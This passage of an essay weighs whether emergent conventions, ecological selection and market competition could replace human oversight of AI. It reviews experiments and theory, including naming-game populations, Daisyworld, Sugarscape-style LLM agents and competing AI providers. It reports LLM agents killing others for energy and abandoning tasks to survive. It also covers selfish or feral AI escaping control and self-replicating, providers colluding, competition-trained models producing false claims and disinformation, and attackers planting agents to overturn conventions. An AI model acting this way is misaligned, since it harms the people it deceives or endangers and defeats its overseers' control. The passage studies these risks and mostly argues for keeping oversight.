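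All four models tested produced populations that agreed on a single letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. The agents mostly repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure, and this was enough to spread one letter through the group.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized a famous game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked said it was playing against one partner. In a two-player game, the best plan is to stick with the first letter that works. If all the agents had done so rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The reply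 is convincing on this point. The models may well have learned from human text how to coordinate with a partner, but the agreement across the population came from their interactions.

The experiment therefore supports the first three premises for one narrow kind of order. The results on which order will form are much less encouraging. Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. For two of the models, this happened even though single agents with empty memories had shown no significant preference among the ten letters.

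The researchers traced this collective bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. On its first move, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third move it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it treated mirror-image histories differently. After failing with M and then Q, it chose M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. As more agents came to prefer M, M succeeded more often, which strengthened their preference.

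The bias was already present in the individual agent, but only in its response to particular histories. A tester could find it by giving one agent every possible memory. With five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories to try for two letters and 100⁵, or ten billion, for ten letters. It's much easier to run the population and observe the result. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test alignment at the level of the group, which is a call for more oversight.

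They also tested how stable the conventions were. Once a population had agreed on one letter, they added a committed minority of agents that always played the other. In the least stable case, a single committed agent (2%) overturned the convention in a Llama 3 population of 48. In the most stable case, with Llama 2, committed agents had to make up 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any committed agents. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

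This range is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on emergent norms. An attacker who controls one agent in fifty might be able to overturn a good convention, though the number needed depends on the model and the convention. A defender might also be able to overturn a bad convention by planting a few committed agents, but in both cases someone outside the population decides what the convention should be.

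The four models are now old, and each population contained copies of only one, so the exact thresholds probably have little bearing on today's mixed populations. A more lasting limitation is that the conventions were letters of the alphabet. No one is better or worse off if a population settles on M rather than Q, so the experiment could not test whether agents tend to settle on conventions that are good for people. The researchers also rewarded agreement on any letter, and the agents did agree, but nothing held them to an outcome chosen in advance.

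### Coordination through shared pressure

When the agents have a useful task, the designer has to say what counts as doing it well. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, coordinated small language models roughly as ants coordinate with scent trails. The models had to fit up to 60 meetings into five rooms over five days without messaging each other or taking orders from a manager.

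Software gave each two-hour block of the schedule a "pressure" score, which rose with empty slots, double-booked people and unevenly used rooms. The agents proposed changes to blocks with high pressure. The software tried each change on a copy of the schedule and kept it only if it lowered the pressure. Credit for earlier improvements faded over time so that agents would return to blocks that had seemed finished.

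The pressure method solved 48.5% of 270 problems. Agents that discussed the problems in assigned roles solved 11.1%, and a hierarchical method solved 1.5%. On the hardest third of the problems, the pressure method solved 15.6% and the others solved none.

Rodriguez also proves that such a system must settle if its parts are independent enough. If every accepted change lowers the pressure of its own block by at least δ and raises that of any other block by at most ε, the total pressure across n blocks falls by at least δ − (n − 1)ε each time. If δ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and there are 20 blocks, each change removes at least 0.31, so a schedule that starts with a pressure of 40 settles within 129 changes. If ε is 0.03, the increases in other blocks could total 0.57, more than the 0.5 reduction, and the proof no longer applies. In the scheduling task ε was zero, because the formula scored each block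 separately. Rodriguez calls a system "aligned" when local improvements also improve the total, but that total reflects only what the formula measures.

The comparison with hierarchy is weaker evidence than it appears. The hierarchical method always worked on the worst block, one change at a time, and tried the same block again when a proposal failed. It made no changes in two thirds of its runs. A manager that moved to another block after a few failures would probably have done better. The pressure method also tried several changes at once and processed about 16 times as much text per problem. On easy problems, it solved 83.3% with either one agent or four, so the score and the filter seem to have mattered more than interaction among agents.

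That filter is also a form of explicit oversight, since it checks every proposed change against a formula that Rodriguez wrote and blocks the ones that fail. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do without a manager to assign their work, but it doesn't show that they can do without anyone to check it. Rodriguez warns that agents may exploit a badly designed score, and that changes that pass the filter individually can still make the whole worse together. He recommends detailed logs, and he would keep a hierarchy for high-stakes work where people must be able to follow the reasons for a decision.

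### Choosing the attractors

Defenders of self-organization have a good reply to much of this. Designers can change the rules of interaction until only good attractors remain. Gershenson calls this guided self-organization and gives the example of traffic lights that adjust to the vehicles around them. He reports that these lights do better than a traditional method that does not adapt, and that they come close to the theoretical best performance at every traffic density.

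For example, suppose the designer changes the refund agents' rule so that an agent reports its mistakes if at least one of the three agents it looks at does. The formula becomes p′ = 1 − (1 − p)³. If only 1% of agents report their mistakes at first, the share rises to 3%, 9%, 24%, 56%, 91% and then 99.9%, without anyone having to watch the agents. Hiding mistakes is no longer an attractor, because a single honest agent is enough to start moving the population away from it.

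But the designer had to know that reporting was the better behaviour and make the agents follow the new rule. Making agents follow a rule is hard when they are language models. A developer can write the prompt and set the rewards, but the conventions in the naming game also depended on how each model responded to its history, which no one had designed. The developer would have to find the attractors by experiment and look again whenever the model changed. This moves oversight from single actions to the rules of interaction, and it could save a great deal of work if the attractors were stable.

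However, stability also makes mistakes harder to correct. If 67% of a population must abandon a convention before it falls, people who discover that it was a mistake will find it as hard to overturn as attackers do. Designers who make a norm this stable therefore also need a reliable way to move the population away from it.

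## Ecological balance and natural selection

Forests and coral reefs can last for thousands of years with nobody in charge, so they are a popular model for a population of AI systems that needs no supervisor. The comparison is used to make two different arguments. One is that a diverse population is stable, because the other members compensate when any one of them misbehaves. The other is that selection removes harmful members, because they fail to survive or reproduce. Neither argument supports the other, since a stable community can contain many parasites and selection often leaves a population less diverse.

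### Diversity and stability

Most ecologists once believed that complex communities were more stable than simple ones. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, challenged them with a mathematical model that built on computer experiments by Ashby and a colleague. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describe May's paper as "something of a polemic". The model works like this:

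1. A community of S species is in equilibrium, so no population is growing or shrinking.
2. Each species damps itself. If something disturbed it alone, its population would return to the old level at a fixed rate, which May set to 1.
3. Each species affects any other with probability C. The effect may be helpful or harmful, and its size is random, with an average of zero and a spread of σ.
4. Something disturbs the populations slightly, and they either return to equilibrium or move further away.

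May showed that a large community of S species almost certainly returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if σ√(SC) is below 1, and almost certainly does not if it is above 1. Here C is the fraction of possible interactions that are present, and σ is the standard deviation of their strengths. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25, the limit is 100 species. A community of 80 species (σ√(SC) = 0.89) is very likely to recover, while one of 120 (1.10) is very likely not to. If the interactions are twice as strong, the limit drops to 25 species.

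The reason lies in the community's eigenvalues, which give the rate at which each pattern of disturbance grows or fades. A pattern fades if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. In a random community, the eigenvalues fill a circle centred at −1 with radius σ√(SC). Adding species or links expands the circle, and once the radius passes 1, the circle extends into positive real values and some disturbance grows.

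The circle is centred at −1 only because of the damping in step 2, which the Allesina Lab website, run by an ecology group in Chicago, calls "some sort of self-regulation". Without damping, the circle would be centred on zero and any interaction would make the community unstable. The stability in May's model therefore comes from the individual species, and their interactions can only reduce it. A population of AI agents would likewise need each agent to be stable on its own, but the ecosystem was supposed to provide much of that stability.

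Real species do not interact at random, and later work showed that the pattern of interaction strongly affects stability. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) derives separate limits for several patterns, and the review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) also gives a formula for pure competition. The table applies these formulas to the same example.

| How linked species affect each other | Condition for stability | Limit on the number of species |
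|---|---|---|
| One gains and the other loses (predator and prey) | σ√(SC) < 2.75 | 757 |
| At random | σ√(SC) < 1 | 100 |
| Both lose (competition) | σ(1.44√(SC) + 0.20) < 1 | 44 |
| Both gain or both lose, at random | σ√(SC) < 0.61 | 37 |
| Both gain (mutualism) | 0.80σC(S − 1) < 1 | 26 |

Predator-prey relationships are the most stable because they form a negative feedback loop. More rabbits feed more foxes, which eat the extra rabbits. Mutualists form a positive loop, since each grows when the other does. It would be rash to apply these numbers to AI, but the ranking is awkward for anyone who expects safety to come from AI systems that help each other, because mutualism is the least stable arrangement in this model.

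Allesina and Tang also found, surprisingly, that arranging predators and prey in realistic food webs made communities less stable. In the published version (2012), they found that predator-prey networks of any size can remain stable, provided that each pair is tightly coupled. Real communities may also compensate for their size. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) mentions evidence that species in more diverse microbial communities interact more weakly.

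May noticed that dividing a community into blocks can make it more stable. With 12 species and 15% of the possible links, his model was almost never stable. When the same number of links were all inside three separate groups of four, it was stable 35% of the time. A company could apply this by keeping its agents in small groups with no contact between groups, but then the stability would come from the company's design rather than the agents' diversity.

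Diversity protects against some shocks. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares a varied AI population to a field sown with several kinds of seed, which a single disease cannot wipe out. If every shop's refund agent ran on the same model, a trick that worked on one would work on all of them. But variety would also make harmful agents harder to correct, because a fix that works on one might not work on another.

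### Daisyworld

The best-known claim that an ecosystem regulates itself is James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep the Earth fit for life. In 1981 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle objected that natural selection could not have produced such an arrangement. Selection works on populations whose members compete and reproduce, but the Earth has no competitors or offspring. And an organism that used its own resources to keep the planet habitable would leave fewer offspring than neighbours that benefited without contributing.

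Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of a planet that has only black and white daisies and a sun that slowly gets brighter. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing below 5°C or above 40°C. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm themselves, while white ones reflect it and stay cool. When the sun is dim, the black daisies grow faster, spread and warm the planet. As the sun brightens, the white ones take over and cool the planet.

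The daisies regulate the temperature well. With Watson and Lovelock's settings, both colours survive while the sun's brightness rises by about 80%. Over that range, a bare planet would warm from about 5 degrees to about 50, but the planet with daisies cools from about 26 degrees to about 19.

A daisy's colour benefits the daisy itself and affects the planet only as a by-product. No daisy makes a sacrifice, which answers Doolittle's point about free riders. But the model works only because a colour that warms a daisy also warms the planet. If black daisies warmed themselves but cooled everything else, they would spread in the cold and make it colder. Regulation also depends on both kinds always growing best at 22.5 degrees. In 1998, Robertson and Robinson let the daisies evolve to grow best at the temperature around them, and regulation broke down.

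AI agents that looked after people in this way would have to meet the same two conditions: anything that benefited the agents would also have to benefit people, and this would have to stay true as the agents adapted. A refund agent that does well because customers are satisfied meets the first condition, as the daisies do, but it would fail the second if it adapted by making it harder to complain.

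Doolittle later revised part of his objection, arguing from 2014 that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction. If some systems are more durable than others, they are the ones that remain after a few billion years, and they have more time to pick up other features that help them last. This makes Gaia possible in principle. But such selection favours the persistence of the whole, and life on Earth has persisted even though nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct.

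### Making survival depend on alignment

The second argument is about selection among AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote an optimistic version from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2015 that a learned system would "soon die out" if it failed to do what we want. Trower's expiring keys, which put a misbehaving agent to sleep, rely on much the same idea.

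Masumori and Ikegami propose a broader approach, ecological and self-organizing alignment, in which agents that act on a society's values would get resources and support, and so last longer than those that do not. They think this has an advantage over training from human feedback, which developers must revise whenever society changes, because agents under pressure to survive would adapt by themselves.

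The proposal appears in the discussion of an experiment modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami used language models as the agents, on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by reaching a food source. An agent with enough energy could use 150 units to produce offspring. It could also give energy to another agent, or kill one and take its energy. Agents that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

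In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Only three of the eight models ever attacked: GPT-4o in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3%. These percentages are imprecise because the published averages and standard deviations match only six trials per condition, so 83.3% is five trials out of six. When the prompt also said that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in only one trial of six, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three.

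Another test examined whether agents would obey an instruction that threatened their survival. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure, and in one version the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

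None of this tests ecological alignment. There were no people in the simulation, so an agent could not earn energy by being useful to them, and it could earn some by killing. Selection also had very little variation to act on, because all the agents in a population, including offspring, ran on the same model. A proper test would put agents with different dispositions in one population, let simulated people control the energy, and check whether the agents that took over were helpful or just good at seeming so.

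The poison test even counts slightly against the proposal, because the models that put survival first abandoned their task. An agent that cares about surviving has a reason to please whoever controls its resources, but also to deceive them or to find resources they do not control.

### What selection would favour

Selection can keep AI systems aligned only if the systems differ in how they treat people, new systems inherit those differences, and whatever decides which systems survive favours the ones that are good for people. These requirements resemble Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, except that Lewontin's conditions don't require the traits that spread to be good for people.

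Hendrycks makes a good case that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Companies offer many different systems and adapt them to different uses. Developers build new models from the designs and data of old ones and imitate their competitors' successes. Some systems spread much further than others.

A small calculation shows how much depends on who does the selecting. Suppose that 1% of refund agents cheat customers, and that cheating is profitable enough for shops to make 10% more copies of these agents in each round. The cheats are in the majority after 49 rounds. Now suppose that somebody catches and deletes a share q of them in every round. The cheats then gain ground only if

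(1 − q) × 1.1 > 1,

which means only if q is below about 9%. Catching one cheat in ten is just enough to make them decline.

This supports the claim that selection can reduce the need for oversight, because overseers can miss most of the cheats and selection will still work against cheating. But somebody has to observe and judge the agents to catch that one cheat in ten. If nobody does, q is zero and selection favours the cheats. Assuming a fixed q is also optimistic, since the cheats that survive each round will tend to be the hardest to catch.

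Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to select for selfish AI systems, even if some developers manage to build altruistic ones. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often perform better. A system that a company relies on for its daily operations is also more likely to be in use a year later than one that is easy to switch off.

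Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks treats all selection as if it were blind. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people decided which dogs would breed, and many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result. Similarly, developers decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, and they try to get rid of the deceptive ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated does not mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", escaping human control and copying themselves.

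This is a strong reply to Hendrycks, but it gives no support to replacing oversight with selection. A breeder sets the standard, watches the animals, judges them and decides which ones may reproduce, which are the same four functions the shop's supervisor performs. Selection is gentle in Boudry and Friederich's account because a breeder oversees it. They largely agree with Hendrycks about what would happen without an overseer.

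The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. They use "ecosystem" for the scenario they consider dangerous. They doubt that breeders will stay in control, especially when anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that many users with different tastes are still breeders, and that medieval farmers developed their crops in the same uncoordinated way.

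Boudry is right that this is not blind selection, but it can still go badly. Breeders may reward traits that harm third parties or the breeders themselves, as he grants when he compares AI systems built to hold people's attention to cigarettes. Breeders can also be wrong about what they are getting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which reveals little about rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the point but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a vicious dog can hurt only a few people before its owner finds out, far fewer than a catastrophic AI failure could.

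In the same essay, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. If so, today's AI systems are unlikely to evolve a selfish drive to survive, but they are equally unlikely to evolve the kind of cooperation that Masumori and Ikegami hope for, which depends on the same struggle. Someone would have to create the survival pressure deliberately to get that cooperation, and doing so would also create the risk that Hendrycks describes.

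### What recovery costs

Even if a population of AI systems returned to balance after every disturbance, people could be harmed in the process. Ecosystems often recover by losing members. When one of May's communities is unstable, species may die out until those that remain can coexist. A forest can grow back after a fire that killed many of its animals. In a society of people and AI systems, a recovery in which people died could still look like a success for the system as a whole.

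Some losses also cannot be undone by removing their cause. In Daisyworld, white daisies can survive until the sun is about 57% brighter than the model's standard setting. Then they all die, and the planet's temperature jumps from about 31°C to about 62°C. Dimming the sun slightly does not bring them back, because the bare ground is now too hot for seedlings. The brightness has to fall to about 22% above the standard before white daisies can grow again, and they return only if some seeds have survived.

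Selection, like the homeostat, reacts only after something has gone wrong. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, there might be nobody left to select a better one. Selection could also fail more slowly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI systems that become so embedded in society that people can no longer reverse their influence. People would then still be alive but unable to select among AI systems as breeders do among animals.

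Boudry doubts that even feral AI systems would bring about the end of the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. This is a fair argument against extinction but a weaker one against disaster, since the Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe without wiping out its hosts. Boudry also mentions an exception, the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction, which had never faced such an intelligent competitor. He argues that feral AI systems, by contrast, would have to compete with domesticated ones working for us. That may be so, but this defence again relies on AI systems that people control.

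Feral AI systems would also be hard to get rid of. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can be reversed. Boudry agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that any imperfect attempt to eradicate self-copying AI systems would favour those best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They disagree mostly about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and broke into other machines to do it. They want precautions now because the damage may be irreversible. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, as it did with nuclear energy and genetically modified crops.

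Despite this, both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need to detect when a group of agents has started to evolve by itself. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for this and should assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

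## Market competition among misaligned systems

Customers act somewhat like breeders, since an AI service grows when people buy it and shrinks when they leave. A customer only has to notice whether she would be better off with a competitor, while a supervisor has to read logs or know how the service works. If that is enough to make providers behave well, it might not matter that the companies are selfish or their AI systems misaligned.

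### Order without a supervisor

The idea goes back to the Scottish economist Adam Smith. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he pointed out that the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply people's dinner mainly because it pays, rather than out of kindness. A baker who sells stale bread loses his customers to the baker next door.

Friedrich Hayek also argued, in a 1945 essay, that the facts an economy runs on are dispersed among millions of people and that no central planner could collect them in time. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world start to use less of it. They don't need to know about the mine, because the higher price gives them a reason to do what an informed planner would have told them to do.

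For anyone worried about the limits of human oversight, the most attractive feature of markets is that customers evaluate the systems they use. A company with a million customers cannot know what each of them needed from a refund agent, but each customer knows her own case. When she leaves for a competitor, she acts on knowledge that no reviewer has and uses her own attention instead of a reviewer's.

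In the early 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved a precise version of Smith's idea, the first welfare theorem. It states that a competitive market reaches an outcome that is Pareto efficient, which means that no rearrangement would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. For people trading a fixed stock of goods, the proof is short:

1. Suppose some rearrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off.
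2. Ann's new goods must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought them already.
3. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones. Otherwise they could have bought those goods and had money left over for something more.
4. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total than the old one. But it consists of the same goods at the same prices, so the total must be the same. This is a contradiction, so no such rearrangement exists.

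The theorem has conditions, and each can fail for AI. Nobody can have market power, meaning that nobody is big enough to set prices. A company without serious competitors can charge more and supply less. Buyers must also know what they are buying. Step 2 assumes that Ann would have bought the better goods if she could afford them, but she might have chosen a worse product because it had a better advertisement.

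Finally, the transaction must have no externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside it. Suppose a restaurant pays £20 for an AI agent to write fake reviews, which bring in £50 of extra profit, and the agent costs its provider £5 to run. The restaurant gains £30 and the provider gains £15, but the diners who believed the reviews lose £100 on bad meals. Competition among providers would make this worse by making fake reviews cheaper and more convincing.

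Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. The theorem takes what people own as given, so a market can be efficient even when someone with nothing to sell goes hungry, as long as feeding her would make someone else worse off.

### Opposite biases cancel

The welfare theorem concerns ordinary goods. The closest equivalent for misaligned AI comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their model, a user called Alice has to choose an action without knowing some facts that the AI systems know. Alice and the providers each have a utility function, which scores every combination of action and facts from 0 to 1 by how good it is from their point of view. The providers can be companies with their own commercial interests, or AI systems whose training went wrong.

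No single provider has to share Alice's goals. Collina and colleagues assume only that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to hers, which they call approximate market alignment. In symbols, there must be weights w₁, …, w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the facts y. Here U₁ to U_k are the providers' utilities, u is Alice's, and ε is the largest error in the match. The constant does no harm, since adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which one is best.

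In the simplest of the games that Collina and colleagues study, Alice uses a single provider:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, a fixed way of responding to whatever a user types. Releasing a trained model is a commitment of this kind.
2. Alice works out how well she would do on average with each provider.
3. She picks the best one and uses no other.
4. She acts, and her action affects every provider's utility, including those she did not pick.

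The last step makes sense in their example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. A company profits when she prescribes its drug, no matter which system she consulted.

Suppose two drug companies each sponsor an AI system that advises the same doctor. One of her patients would do better with exercise than with either company's drug, but only the AI systems have the data to determine this. Each system's utility function gives the patient's health the same value as the doctor does, but adds 0.2 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.2 if she prescribes the competitor's.

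| Treatment | Doctor | System A | System B | Average of A and B | Average with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Exercise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither system is aligned with the doctor, but their biases are opposite, so the average of their utilities matches hers exactly and ε is zero. System A has an incentive to recommend drug A, which gives it a utility of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for exercise. If the doctor followed that advice, system B would get only 0.3. System B could get 0.6 by recommending exercise, because the doctor would then choose system B.

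Collina and colleagues prove that this works in general. Let V be Alice's average utility in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider would gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Let V* be what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider. Then V is at least V* − 2ε. The proof is again by contradiction:

1. Suppose that V is less than V* − 2ε.
2. Any provider could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. Alice would then choose that provider, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider had switched.
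3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. Each of them therefore rates the present outcome at least as highly as the aligned one, and so does any weighted average of them.
4. The weighted average in the market alignment condition matches Alice's utility to within ε, apart from the constant. It rates the aligned outcome at V* − c − ε or more, and the present one at V − c + ε or less.
5. So V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which means that V is at least V* − 2ε after all.

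If Alice were doing badly, at least one provider would gain by telling her the truth. Nobody has to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

### A bias that every provider shares

Competition cannot cancel a bias that all providers share. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes either company's drug, because any prescription brings patients back for more. The last column of the table shows the new average, which now favours drugs over exercise. The best available correction is to subtract a constant 0.15, which leaves the average 0.15 too high for the drugs and 0.15 too low for exercise. With equal weights, ε is therefore 0.15 and the guarantee weakens by 0.3, so competition could leave the doctor 0.3 worse off than an aligned system would.

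Adding more companies with the same bias would not help. If every provider has the same extra preference, and it is worth r more to them in some outcomes than in others, then ε is r/2 and Alice can lose up to r in the worst case. Companies that also compete over whose drug she prescribes may still try to be more honest than their rivals so that she picks them. But if the two companies differ from Alice only in their shared bias, they have nothing to compete over, and both can recommend drugs to everyone.

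AI providers could plausibly share biases. Those that charge by use all gain when people use AI more than is good for them, and those that sell advertising all gain from holding people's attention.

Collina and colleagues also consider providers that try to match Alice's goals but miss at random. If the errors are independent and average to zero, enough providers will satisfy the condition. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten possible states, it takes 415 providers to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1, though fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights. However, the errors of real providers are unlikely to be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text.

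### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues ran three tests of whether a mixture of AI systems matches a user more closely than any single system does. In each test, they fitted the mixture's weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

The ETHICS test used 1,000 short moral scenarios. GPT-4.1 mini stood in for Alice, with a prompt telling it to judge like an ordinary person. The providers were the same model with 100 reworded versions of that prompt. The best mixture of providers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider's.

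The MovieLens test compared 100 similar variants with real people's average ratings of films. The best mixture with weights adding up to 1 reduced the error by about 71%. A simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single variant, so the gain depended on how the variants were weighted. When the weights only had to be non-negative, the best mixture gave weight to just 26 of the 100 variants on average.

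The OpinionQA test came closest to a real market. It compared Americans' answers to opinion surveys with nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of several surveys, the best non-negative mixture of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the error.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they report mean squared error, which is a weaker measure than ε. It averages the error over all the questions, while ε is the largest error on any of them. A mixture could match Alice's judgments on most films and scenarios and still be badly wrong about a decision that could seriously harm her. In the ETHICS test, Alice was also a copy of the model she was judging, so the standard included any bias built into that model.

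Collina and colleagues then simulated the competition with up to six providers. Alice always did at least as well as the theorem's guarantee and usually better, and in most cases adding a second provider helped her significantly. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help her when the market alignment condition fails.

### What Alice has to do

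The guarantee also assumes, among other things, that providers commit to their rules before Alice chooses. This assumption fits a model with fixed weights, but a company that replaces its model every few months could attract her with an honest version and then switch to a biased one. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that agents may need a different theory if they change over time.

Another assumption is that the providers do not collude. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and here the providers play the game only once. If they competed repeatedly, they could punish any that stopped colluding, so AI agents could keep fixing prices in a market that appears competitive.

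They must also respond to each other, as an example with a judge and two lawyers demonstrates. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, the prosecutor benefits only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals. Their utilities add up exactly to the judge's, but suppose that each lawyer argues as if the other did not exist:

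- The prosecutor gives no information, because a judge who knows nothing more will convict.
- The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. A defendant reported as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for an acquittal if the judge resolves ties that way.

The judge hears both sides but still lets half of the guilty go free, averaging 5/3 when 2 was possible. Access to several biased sources is therefore enough only if a provider notices that a competitor is misleading the user and sees a gain in exposing it.

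Above all, Alice has to know how well she would do on average with each provider, including any consequences that appear only later. Evaluating providers in this way is explicit oversight, because Alice performs all four of the supervisor's functions and corrects providers by taking her business elsewhere. Competition saves her from checking every answer, because she can choose a provider once and then rely on it. The theorem therefore supports a relocation claim. It would support a replacement claim only if she could choose well without evaluating any provider.

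Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, its guarantee covers only Alice's interests. If she runs a fraud, competition will give her nearly as much help as an AI system perfectly aligned with her would. The theorem does not protect the people she cheats, because they are outside the transaction.

### When the audience sees only the pitch

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens when the judges are easier to fool. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 people with different biographies.

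El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two versions of a message, the audience votes, and the model trains on the winner. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task and flagged harmful ones.

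The table shows the results of training with text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harmful behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
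| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In relative terms, false claims rose 14% for Llama in sales, and disinformation rose 26% in its campaign statements and 189% in Qwen's social media posts. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased for both models. In one typical case, a trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description did not mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

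Some of the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two numbers in each pair come from different training runs. The sales result for Llama may also be noise. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged 26 of the 1,024 pitches both before and after training with text feedback. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, was consistent across all three checks. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%, so competitive pressure does not always increase disinformation.

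El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. False product claims and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change overall and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gains in persuasion also appeared with real people. A model that had gained 5.9 points with simulated customers gained 6.2 with human raters.

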